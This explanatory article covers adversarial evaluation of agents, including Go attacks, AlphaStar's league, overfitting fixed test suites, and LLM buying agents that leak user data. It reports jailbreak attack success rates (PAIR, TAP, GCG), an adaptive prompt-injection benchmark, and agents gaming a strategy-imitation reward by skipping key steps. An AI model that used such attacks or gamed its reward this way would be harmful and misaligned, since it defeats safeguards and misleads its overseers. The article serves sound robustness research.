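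Czempin and Gleave also describe an earlier study by Vinitsky and colleagues (2020), in which adversaries disturbed the physics of a single agent's environment. Training against a population of these adversaries made the agent more robust, but the benefits levelled off at fairly small population sizes. Vinitsky and colleagues tested their agents with adversaries from other training runs, whereas Czempin and Gleave trained new adversaries against each finished agent.

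### Held-out and targeted adversaries

A *held-out adversary* is one from another training run. The agent has never faced it, so a good result shows that the agent has learned more than how to beat the adversaries it trained against. But nobody chose or trained the held-out adversary with this agent in mind, whereas a retrained adversary is *targeted* at the finished agent.

Suppose one in every hundred sellers uses a tactic that defeats the buying agent. A test with ten randomly chosen held-out sellers would miss the tactic about 90% of the time (0.99^10). A seller in training can learn the tactic from occasional chance successes, because each success makes it more likely to use the tactic in later deals.

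Further training raised the original cyclic adversary's win rate against the vision transformer from 2.5% to 78%, even though the transformer was now searching 128 times as many positions. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues tried their adversary on two other Go programs without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But a Go expert on the team who had studied the attack beat Leela Zero by hand, even when the program used 100,000 visits.

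A held-out adversary can occasionally beat an agent more often than one trained against that agent. The cyclic adversary trained for the December 2023 KataGo network won 27% of its games against that network at 65,536 visits. The one later trained for the May 2024 network won 35% against the same December network, with about a quarter as much new training. Tseng and colleagues guess that the first adversary had settled on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. Running old and borrowed adversaries is therefore worthwhile even after training a new one.

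A recent study of language-model agents relied on a held-out opponent. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained agents to protect the person they act for. A buying agent, for instance, shouldn't reveal its user's budget when a seller asks how flexible the price is. During training, another language model read each reply and tried to work out the user's private information. This opponent never learned. With U for progress on the user's task and L for the share of private information recovered, weighted by how harmful each item would be, the agent's reward was

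U − 0.5 L.

Leakage fell from 57.7% to 19.0% for a small Qwen model and from 37.0% to 5.6% for a Llama model. Huang and colleagues then replaced the opponent with Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not used in training these agents. The Qwen agent kept 86.5% of its reduction in leakage, and the Llama agent 82.5%.

This is good evidence that the agents hadn't just learned to hide information from one particular model, but much weaker evidence that a determined seller would fail. The seller's opening messages come from the benchmark, and the test scores a single reply, so a new opponent interprets the reply but doesn't change what the agent is asked. A seller trained against the finished agent could learn to ask different questions. A promising target would be the agent's habit, which Huang and colleagues found in the remaining failures, of adding an unrequested supporting fact to a legitimate request.

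Even with the questions fixed, a single reading of a reply can miss many private items. Huang and colleagues ran the training opponent at four levels of randomness, and the four runs together recovered 26% to 39% more private items than any single run. On an outside benchmark, the Qwen agent's rate of harmful failures fell from 41.7% to 12.0%, but its leak rate fell only from 12.0% to 10.2%.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model together with an attacker that tried to make it produce harmful text, then ran several established attack methods directly against the finished model. The table gives the attack success rates for this model and for Self-RedTeam, an earlier defence.

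| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (readable prompts) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP (readable prompts) | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

The new defence clearly helped against attacks optimised for this model. It worked best against the readable prompts that it was mainly designed to stop, and did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against GCG. But the attack methods were standard, and the model might do worse against an attack designed around its defence.

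Some developers avoid depending on the agent's training. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, rewrites its attacks until they get past whatever defence is in place. It points out that retraining a detector on these attacks only leads to another round, in which the attacker again moves last. The defences that held up best in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, limit where the agent may get the details of each action instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Similarly, a spending limit outside the buying agent's control would hold however persuasive the seller was, but the seller could still try to get the agent to pay too much within the limit. Wang and colleagues' rule against early passing likewise stopped the first attack completely but did nothing about the cyclic one.

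## What does AlphaStar's league show about keeping and renewing exploiters?

In the Go experiments, the defended network practised against one adversary at a time, while AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, practised against hundreds of opponents, including new ones that kept training to beat it. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) call this population a *league* in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

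In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy each other's buildings. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each plays one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units. Strategies tend to beat each other in a cycle, so an agent that trains only against itself can keep cycling through them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about the project, explains this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, and then rock again. Each version beats the one before it but forgets how to beat older ones.

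A common remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which the agent trains against all its past versions equally often. DeepMind found that this was not enough to produce strong StarCraft agents. The league adds exploiters, which are trained to expose the main agent's flaws even if they lose to every other agent.

### Who plays whom

Every agent in the league starts as a copy of a network that learned to imitate human players. Twelve agents then train at once. Each race has two *league exploiters*, one *main exploiter* and one *main agent*, the one DeepMind wants to make strong. From time to time, each agent adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. After 44 days, training had produced almost 900 players.

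| Agent | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35%), all frozen players (50%), old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Continues training and never resets |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with their older versions as a warm-up | When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always resets to the imitation network |
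| League exploiter | All frozen players | When it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | Resets with 25% probability, otherwise continues |

When a main exploiter's chance of beating the current main agents is below 20%, it plays half its games against their earlier versions, more often against those close to its own level. This warm-up gives weak exploiters some wins to learn from, like the curriculum in the Go attacks.

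A main exploiter has to beat only the current main agents, so it can use a strategy that would fail against other players. A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the league can beat. Both kinds are often easy to beat once an opponent knows their strategy. Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles in which player A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone.

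The league therefore both keeps and renews its adversaries. The frozen players are like a fixed suite, except that new ones keep being added, and they stop the main agent from forgetting how to beat old opponents. The main exploiters are closer to retrained adversaries because they repeatedly start again and train against the current agent, but the main agent keeps learning while they train.

### How the league picks opponents

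With hundreds of frozen players available, choosing among them at random would waste most games on opponents that the main agent already beats. AlphaStar uses *prioritised fictitious self-play*, which favours the opponents that cause the most trouble. Let x_B be the probability that the learning agent beats frozen player B. The agent then plays B with probability

f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. The default weighting is

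f(x) = (1 − x)^p,

where a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours evenly matched ones. Main exploiters use it in their warm-up, and so do main agents that are struggling.

Suppose the agent beats four frozen players 100%, 70%, 50% and 20% of the time. The table shows how often it would play each one, using values of p chosen only for illustration.

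| Agent's chance of winning | Equal shares | (1 − x)^p with p = 1 | (1 − x)^p with p = 2 | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 25% | 19% | 9% | 34% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% | 26% | 40% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 65% | 26% |

The weighting matters most when a single exploiter joins a large league. Suppose the agent beats each of 99 frozen players 95% of the time but a new exploiter only 10% of the time, for an average win rate of 94%. With equal shares, it would meet the exploiter in 1% of its games, and those games would have little effect on its training. With p = 2, it meets the exploiter in 77% of its games. Once it learns to beat the exploiter 95% of the time, that share falls to 1%.

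The choice between mean and minimum also arises in training. Equal shares push the agent to raise its average result over the league, while the default weighting pushes it to raise its worst result. Vinyals and colleagues chose the default weighting because, in a game with so many cycles, an agent trained for the best average may be easy to exploit.

### What each part of the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately in a simplified setting with one map, only Protoss players and shorter training. They began with leagues that contained no exploiters and varied only how the main agents chose opponents. Elo is a rating calculated from match results. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

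| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equal shares | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Only itself | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half itself, half prioritised past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Pure self-play produced an agent rated almost as highly as the mixture, but that agent typically lost more than half its games to at least one of its own predecessors. A developer looking only at Elo might have missed this weakness and considered the old versions unnecessary.

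They then added the exploiters to the mixture in the last row:

| League | Elo of the main agent | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

*Relative population performance* compares whole leagues. Imagine a game in which each of two leagues secretly sends out one of its agents to play a match. Let P_ij be the probability that agent i of the first league beats agent j of the second, and let p_i and q_j be the probabilities with which the leagues send out these agents when both choose optimally. The first league's score is

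Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j P_ij.

A low score means that the rival league can nearly always find an answer to whatever the first league sends out.

These large improvements support the idea that renewed exploiters add something that old versions of the agent do not. It is less clear whether the agents also became harder to exploit. Vinyals and colleagues present relative population performance as a measure of exploitability, but it counts only the opponents in the rival league. The Elo ratings also come from a fixed set of opponents, including 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full league. An agent that had practised with league exploiters might have an advantage against some of these. Neither measure involved training a new adversary against the finished agents.

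Some of the gain may also have come from having more opponents of any kind. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) built a smaller version of the league in *TStarBot-X*. They suspect that league exploiters could be replaced by the same number of extra games against the main agent's past versions without much loss, but they didn't test this directly.

### How robust was AlphaStar?

In the full league, the main exploiters did worse against the rest of the league as training went on. The main agents also improved against a held-out set of adversaries, which they never trained against. Vinyals and colleagues built this set by training agents to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as building flying units early. They take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust.

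Vinyals and colleagues then entered AlphaStar in the game's official online ranking system, where it played 30 final games with each race. It reached the top division, Grandmaster, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. But it played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. The researchers stopped an earlier round of testing after 50 games because the agent was no longer anonymous, and they later used several accounts to make it harder to recognise. They write that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

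A buying agent that deals with the same sellers every week would not have this protection. AlphaStar also seems to have needed it. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player who had faced an earlier version, said in DeepMind's announcement that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. DeepMind published recordings of the ranked games, and other researchers searched them for losses. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, report that Grandmaster players beat AlphaStar easily with uncommon strategies such as the *cannon rush*, in which a player sneaks gun towers into the opponent's base early in the game. They blame poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was building. Han and colleagues describe a similar game, in which AlphaStar ignored an enemy worker hidden near its base and then lost to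 an early attack.

AlphaStar improved against the 17 validation strategies, which included a cannon rush, but still lost to people who used that attack. The agents in the suite were probably less skilled at it than a Grandmaster, and the overall score can rise even if the result against one strategy is poor.

### Why exploiters get weaker

As with the chess exploiter, a main exploiter that stops winning may be too weak to find the main agent's remaining vulnerabilities. This is plausible because a main exploiter resets after at most 4 billion steps (about 22 hours at AlphaStar's training speed), while the main agent never resets and had trained for about 190 billion steps by day 44. An exploiter therefore had about 2% of the main agent's training by the end, but a much larger share near the beginning. The exploiters would have done worse over time even if every version of the main agent had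 been equally vulnerable to an adversary with a tenth of its training.

Exploiters also start from a network that imitates human play well, so they don't need to learn the game from scratch. Han and colleagues note that AlphaStar's league exploiters kept improving even though they reset about every two days on average. They infer that exploiters starting from the imitation network could quickly become competitive with the main agent. This is some evidence that the time limit wasn't far too short, although an exploiter that plays well in general may still fail to find one agent's particular weakness.

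Problems are easier to see in the smaller leagues. Han and colleagues trained only Zerg players on a single map, and processed games at about one-fiftieth of AlphaStar's total speed. At that speed, training one exploiter for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days. Exploiters given fewer steps could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as training continued. In a five-day run with AlphaStar's mix of roles, the agents' play also became less varied, until nearly all of them were building the same five kinds of unit. An evaluator who saw only the exploiters' falling win rate might have concluded that the main agent was becoming robust.

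Huang, Wu and colleagues found the same decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league with Protoss players and trained it for ten days. Their exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. But when they tested this agent against every player in their rebuilt league and in a second, improved league, it won only 1% of its games against the opponent that beat it most often. This figure applies to their ten-day reconstruction and not to DeepMind's agent, which trained for longer and with far more computing power. Still, it shows that an agent can remain badly exploitable even as its own exploiters lose the ability to beat it.

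### Giving exploiters a strategy to try

Huang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the exploiters faded because searching the whole game for a weakness becomes too hard once the main agent is strong. In their improved league, called ROA-Star, most exploiters therefore receive a particular strategy to follow. They took 193 strategies from recordings of human games, each described mainly by the order in which a player constructs buildings and units. Whenever an exploiter resets, it becomes one of three types:

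- **Exploitative (30% of resets).** It starts as a copy of the current main agent and follows one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often. Since it already plays the strategy well, it can concentrate on small errors in how the main agent handles its units.
- **Explorative (50%).** It starts from the imitation network and follows one of the strategies that the main agent carries out least accurately. These are strategies that the main agent has hardly practised.
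- **Unrestricted (20%).** It chooses its own strategy, like the exploiters in AlphaStar.

An explorative exploiter has to carry out its strategy accurately to test what it is supposed to test. AlphaStar's method rewards an agent for overall similarity to the target strategy, and Huang, Wu and colleagues found that agents could collect this reward by building the common units and skipping the important ones. They instead rewarded each correct step up to the first mistake. On each of six neglected strategies, exploiters got the final step right after completing all the earlier ones 0% of the time with the old reward and between 50% and 80% of the time with the new one.

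Here is how the two main agents did after ten days, against all the players in both leagues:

| Main agent | Average win rate | Lowest win rate against any player |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt AlphaStar | 70.2% | 1% |
| ROA-Star | 84.1% | 44% |

The averages differ by 14 percentage points and the minimums by 43. Some of the improvement comes from other changes, because ROA-Star also learned to guess what its opponent was building and was rewarded for useful scouting. But in shorter tests that isolated the exploiters, giving them random strategies made the main agent more robust, and choosing the strategies deliberately helped more.

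The same idea would work for the buying agent. An evaluator could assign one seller to stall, another to invent rival bids and a third to change the terms at the last minute, then train each against the buyer using only its assigned tactic. That would make long, unrewarding sequences, such as five refusals in a row, much easier to discover. But it would also limit the search to tactics somebody had already thought of, which is presumably one reason to keep some exploiters unrestricted.

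Huang, Wu and colleagues also ran the repeated-play test that AlphaStar's ranked games had left out. Three professional players each played ROA-Star 20 times over two sessions a week apart. They could watch recordings between games, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 10, 12 and 10 games against the three players. It led all of them at first, but its win rate dropped as they learned more about it. Huang, Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that beat it continually. That is fair for 20 games, but two of the players erased ROA-Star's early lead and tied with it, so it must have lost more than half of its later games against them and might have done worse in a longer series.

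### Retraining exploiters against finished agents

None of these StarCraft studies froze the final main agent and trained a new exploiter against it for as long as needed. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on classic fighting games, includes this test for several training methods, using Street Fighter II with both players as the same character. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents the same results.

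The methods included league training and *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which repeatedly trains a new agent against the best mixture of all the opponent's earlier agents. The researchers took the highest-rated agent from each method, froze it and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. They did this separately for agents on the left and right of the screen. An agent that played perfectly would hold every exploiter to 50%.

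| Training method | Training steps (left / right) | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| League | 647 / 630 million | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 million | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 million | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 46 / 46 million | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
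| Trained only against the built-in opponent | – | – | 99% / 99% |

By the benchmark's formula, the Elo ratings suggest that the league's left-hand agent would beat the right-hand agent from fictitious self-play in about 96% of games. Yet exploiters beat these two agents 94% and 95% of the time. League training made the agent much stronger against other agents from the experiment but barely changed its results against an opponent trained to beat it.

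People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by combining a defensive crouch with well-timed low kicks. Ding interprets the results as evidence that methods such as league training and PSRO improve robustness a little, since agents trained with them did better than the one trained only against the built-in opponent. As in the Pokémon tests, though, the win rates are too close to 100% to distinguish the agents well.

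This small experiment ran on a single server with eight GPUs, and the league's exploiters may have been too weak to teach the main agent much. It doesn't show how AlphaStar would have done in the same test, but it does show that an agent trained in a league still needs to be tested this way.

### What carries over to evaluation

The case for keeping old opponents applies easily to the evaluation of other agents. Any agent that a developer continues to train may forget what it learned earlier, and the self-play result shows that a general rating can fail to reveal this. Each new version should therefore also play its predecessors.

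Renewing exploiters is also worthwhile, though the league studies suggest choosing their starting points carefully. An exploiter that resets can find something new, while one that inherits from an earlier exploiter can develop an attack further. Han and colleagues used both kinds and found that too much inheritance can make the main agent's training unstable, because several strong exploiters with similar strategies join the league in quick succession. At one stage, their main agent built anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent walled off its own base, before seeing any aircraft, because a strong exploiter at the time always followed the wall with an air attack. If a renewed exploiter does badly, the evaluator can give it a specific strategy to try, as Huang, Wu and colleagues did, or run borrowed exploiters, as in the Go tests.

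The league's internal win rates can't be used to evaluate the main agent, because they include games against frozen exploiters it trains against. Like KataGo's wins over its earlier adversaries, they show only that training worked against those opponents.

An evaluator would also need a different stopping rule. In AlphaStar's league, a main exploiter stops as soon as it beats the main agents in more than 70% of games, because by then it is a useful training partner. But an evaluator wants to know how bad the weakness is. A seller that overcharges the buying agent in 70% of deals might reach 99% with another day of training, and the developer would need the second figure to judge how much money is at risk.

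## How do developers come to overfit a fixed suite?

An agent overfits a suite when it scores better there than its results against other co-players would justify. The developer of the tuned rock-paper-scissors agent adjusted it to the suite on purpose, but suite scores can also become misleading by accident. The table shows four ways this could happen with the buying agent.

| Route | What happens | Possible without intent? |
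|---|---|---|
| Direct training | The developer trains the buyer against the suite's own sellers | Rarely, for example if a shared collection of training games includes the suite |
| Selection | The developer builds 200 versions and releases the one with the best suite score | Yes |
| Leakage | The buyer's language model learns from web pages that contain the sellers' code or describe their tactics | Yes |
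| Staleness | The sellers stay the same while new buyers have weaknesses that none of them probes | Yes |

A buyer agent can pass a stale suite and still lose badly to a seller that the suite lacks, so staleness misleads in the same way as overfitting. It is not overfitting in the strict sense, because the agent hasn't adapted to the suite.

### Direct training and leakage

Practice against one known opponent may teach an agent little about others. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports this result in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote programs and improved each one against a single opponent. Together, these specialists beat or drew with 283 of 294 programs written by people, but any one specialist beat only about 28% of them. When each new program had to beat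 all its predecessors instead, later programs did increasingly well against the human-written ones.

A public suite can leak through a language model's training data even if the agent never plays against the suite during development, because the web text that language models learn from can include the suite's code and papers about it. A language model that had read about the rock-paper-scissors program based on the digits of pi could in principle win every round against it without being any better against the others. The Core War test may have a similar problem, because people have written programs for the game for over forty years and the language model may have seen some of the 294 programs in training. If it did, this doesn't seem to have helped the specialists much.

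An evaluator can look for leakage by changing a co-player's details while keeping its tactic. If a buyer ignores a seller's false claim of a rival offer but gives in when the seller rewords it, the buyer may have recognised the original wording.

### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose a developer has k equally good versions of an agent and tests each one for n episodes against the suite. If single-episode scores have a standard deviation of s, each version's average has a standard error of s/√n. Some versions will be lucky, and the developer will pick the luckiest. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the best score exceeds the true score by an expected amount of at most about

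s √(2 ln k / n).

With s = 0.5, n = 400 and k = 200, the standard error is 0.025 and √(2 ln 200) is about 3.26, so the inflation is about 0.08. With 40,000 episodes per version, the inflation falls to about 0.008. The number of versions matters much less than the number of episodes. Testing 40,000 versions for 400 episodes each would raise the inflation only from 0.08 to 0.12.

Developers can overfit a fixed suite without cheating, because choosing the best of many saved versions is ordinary practice. This kind of selection can also distort public rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by people's votes, let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Some of that gain could be real if the variants differ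 in quality, but experiments on the live site showed that submitting several copies of the same model can also raise the best score.

More episodes reduce this error but can't make up for an adversary that the suite lacks. Let Ŝ be the score that the developer reports, S the score that the same agent would get over unlimited episodes against the suite, and W its worst case over all co-players. Then

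Ŝ − W = (Ŝ − S) + (S − W).

Increasing the number of episodes, n, shrinks only Ŝ − S. Suppose all 200 buyers keep an average of 0.60 of the available surplus against the suite's sellers, but only 0.10 against a seller that refuses five times. If the suite doesn't include that seller, the best reported score will be up to about 0.68 with 400 episodes per buyer and about 0.61 with 40,000. In both cases, the buyer would still keep only 0.10 against the missing seller.

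If the versions really differ, precise measurement can lead to a worse choice. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a developer who ran few episodes might pick the uniform player by luck. With enough episodes, they would almost always pick the tuned agent, which is the easiest to exploit.

### When each score shapes the next version

The formula assumes that the developer designed all the versions before seeing any scores. But developers usually look at one score before deciding what to try next. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse of test data, and it can produce much larger errors.

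In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed that using a test set to choose a classifier's attributes can inflate its score on that set. Each of their 20,000 examples had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used half of the examples for training and held out the rest as a test set. They then found attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out half.

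*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler attack on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50% on the public leaderboard, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. With 1,000 lists and 4,000 test questions, a rough calculation gives a leaderboard score of about 53% for the best single list and about 61% for the combined list, though both would score 50% on new questions. With k lists and n questions, the overestimate grows with √(ln k / n) if the attacker picks the best list and with √(k/n) if the attacker combines lists.

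A developer could do the same to a suite by accident. They might try hundreds of small random changes to the buyer, keep every change that raised its score, and combine them.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, shows a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. It also rounds the scores it shows. If the margin is 0.05 and four versions of the buyer score 0.60, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.71, the developer sees 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70. They can't tell that the second version did slightly better than the first and the third slightly worse, so they have no small differences to combine.

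With the Ladder, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (ln k / n)^(1/3), even if participants choose each submission after seeing all earlier scores. In simulations of the voting attack with 4,000 labels, Kaggle's usual method became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as chance alone would produce. Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with the Ladder, using 1,785 usable submissions, and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary competition, but it doesn't test the protection against overfitting, because participants in that competition had hardly overfitted.

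*Thresholdout*, a method from Dwork and colleagues, works similarly. It compares a model's training score with its score on the held-out data. If the scores are close, it returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a limited budget of such answers.

Evaluators who use co-players have an advantage over Kaggle here because they can create new test episodes whenever they like. If the suite's sellers offer new products and use new random numbers in every test, luck in one test won't carry over to the next. But the sellers themselves stay the same, so a developer can still adapt to them.

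### Evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle

In practice, researchers have reused some test sets for years with surprisingly little harm. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested a decade's worth of classifiers on new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures. The new sets were built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

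The pattern of these drops in accuracy suggests a cause other than overfitting. Newer classifiers came after more years of tuning on the old test sets, so overfitting should have made their accuracy drop more, but it dropped less. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could almost exactly restore the original ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest of their candidate pictures.

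*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) avoided the problem of harder pictures by using data from 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores participants see during the competition, and a private part that decides the winner. Participants could therefore overfit the public part but not the private one. The two scores were mostly similar, and even among the top submissions any overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

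One likely reason is that most participants don't attack the leaderboard. Blum and Hardt point out that people who only check whether their latest entry clearly beats their best one are effectively following the Ladder's rule already. The record for automatic tuning is more mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 40% of tuning runs, further tuning led to a model that did worse on new data than an earlier choice would have.

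### Does this reassure when opponents can respond?

The picture and Kaggle studies tested models on new examples of the same kind. The equivalent for the buying agent would be new sellers from the same source as the suite's sellers. Let F be the buyer's average score against such sellers. The gap left after unlimited episodes then splits in two:

S − W = (S − F) + (F − W).

The studies suggest that reusing a test set needn't make S − F large, but their test sets were large. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that the typical error for a model designed without looking at the test set shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of test examples. It also notes that N is usually at least ten thousand in machine learning, so 1/√N is usually at most 0.01. In a test of how an agent handles unfamiliar co-players, N is the number of co-players, however many episodes each one plays. For the 43 rock-paper-scissors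 programs, 1/√N is 0.15, and for three sellers it is 0.58.

The exceptions among the Kaggle competitions support this concern. Many had very small test sets or public and private parts that weren't random samples of the same data. One competition, on decoding brain recordings, had 4,058 test examples, but they came from only seven people and weren't split at random. A suite that runs thousands of episodes with a handful of co-players has the same structure. The effect can be large. Lanctot and colleagues trained one rock-paper-scissors agent on 33 programs and another on all 43, and the first did much worse than the second against the ten programs it hadn't trained on.

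The studies provide no evidence about F − W, because photographs don't react to the classifier. A seller who can study the buying agent is in the same position as the adaptive attackers that beat the hardened Go programs and the defences trained on known attacks. So the ImageNet and Kaggle results are a good reason to trust a large suite's ranking of agents that will meet many ordinary co-players, but they give little reassurance about how an agent will do against a co-player who looks for its weaknesses.

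Every classifier scored at least about ten points lower on a carefully rebuilt ImageNet test, even though no attacker was involved. Small differences between the suite's sellers and real ones could have as large an effect.

### Fixed and changing opponents in capture the flag

A fixed evaluator can also hold back development. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated game of capture the flag at sea between two teams of three agents. They used a language model to rewrite whole strategy programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, repeatedly keeping and rewriting the versions that scored well. All runs started from the same four hand-written strategies.

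Two existing systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, tested every new program against a fixed set of opponents. The researchers' own system, FAMOU, added each new champion to the set, doubled the weight of the opponent that the champion did worst against, and checked leading programs over 20 games per opponent instead of three.

Each system ran three times with each of two language models, for 400 rounds of rewriting. The final test used ten fixed opponents and 20 games against each. Five were familiar from development and five were new. These are the average win rates, with some of the figures for familiar opponents worked out from the overall and new-opponent results:

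| System | Language model | Familiar opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |

With DeepSeek, a developer who looked only at results against familiar opponents would have chosen ShinkaEvolve's programs. Against new opponents, those programs won barely a third of their games, while FAMOU's won nearly twice as often.

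It is less clear how much of this difference came from changing the opponents. To find out, Li and colleagues switched off parts of FAMOU in single runs with Gemini. They used a combined score that gives 70% of the weight to the win rate and 30% to the winning margin:

| Version of FAMOU | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.521 |
| Champions not added as opponents | 0.450 |
| No extra weight on the hardest opponent | 0.424 |
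| Three-game tests only | 0.385 |
| All three features off | 0.432 |

The complete system's score had a standard deviation of 0.108 across its three Gemini runs, so most of these differences could be luck. The drop from leaving out the champions was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). The score fell most when the system went back to three-game tests, which is a problem with selection more than with stale opponents. In early experiments, three-game scores barely correlated with scores from 20 to 40 games (0.11).

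Other differences between the systems probably mattered too. With all three features off, FAMOU still scored 0.432, compared with 0.319 for ShinkaEvolve and 0.257 for OpenEvolve using the same language model. The systems also ran for the same number of rounds but not with the same computing power, and FAMOU used more per round because of its extra tests. Kumar and colleagues' Core War study has fewer of these complications because it used one system throughout, and its results also favour a growing set of opponents.

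The new opponents in the capture-the-flag test were also fixed, hand-written programs. FAMOU's best strategy placed first with real vehicles and third in simulation against other teams' entries in a 2026 competition. But nobody trained an adversary against the finished strategies, so they may still be easy to exploit.

### Hidden suites

Hiding the suite makes it much harder for developers to train on it directly and for its contents to leak. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the analysis is finished. But developers can still tune an agent to the parts of the test they know, even if the co-players are hidden.

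Developers can overfit a fixed suite by tailoring agents to the parts of it that aren't hidden, as happened in a public contest based on Melting Pot. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23 teams took part and that the organisers tested the final entries on 51 hidden scenarios. The winner still used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular game worlds, which was possible because Melting Pot hides only the co-players. The paper also estimates how much each entry's score depended on cooperative abilities. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that didn't call for cooperation, so a high score wasn't good evidence of the skill the contest was meant to measure.

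Co-players are also harder to keep secret than labels. Kaggle can score an answer without revealing the correct one, but a seller can't bargain with an agent without showing it offers. If the developer runs the agent on its own servers, the developer's logs will contain everything the sellers said. The evaluator can prevent this by running the agent on separate hardware, but then the developer has to hand over a copy of the agent. Keeping the suite secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether its sellers are any good.

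### Rotation

Rotation means replacing some or all of the co-players from time to time. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and, after each round of a competition, using the old one for development. Developers of the buying agent could then study last year's sellers openly while the evaluator tests with new ones. Leibo and colleagues similarly planned to use newer and stronger learning agents as the co-players in future Melting Pot scenarios.

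Using new sellers limits the damage from leakage and selection, because knowing the old ones becomes less useful. It helps with staleness only if the new sellers probe weaknesses that current buyers have. Three new sellers that use the old tactics at different prices would not expose the buyer that gives in after five refusals.

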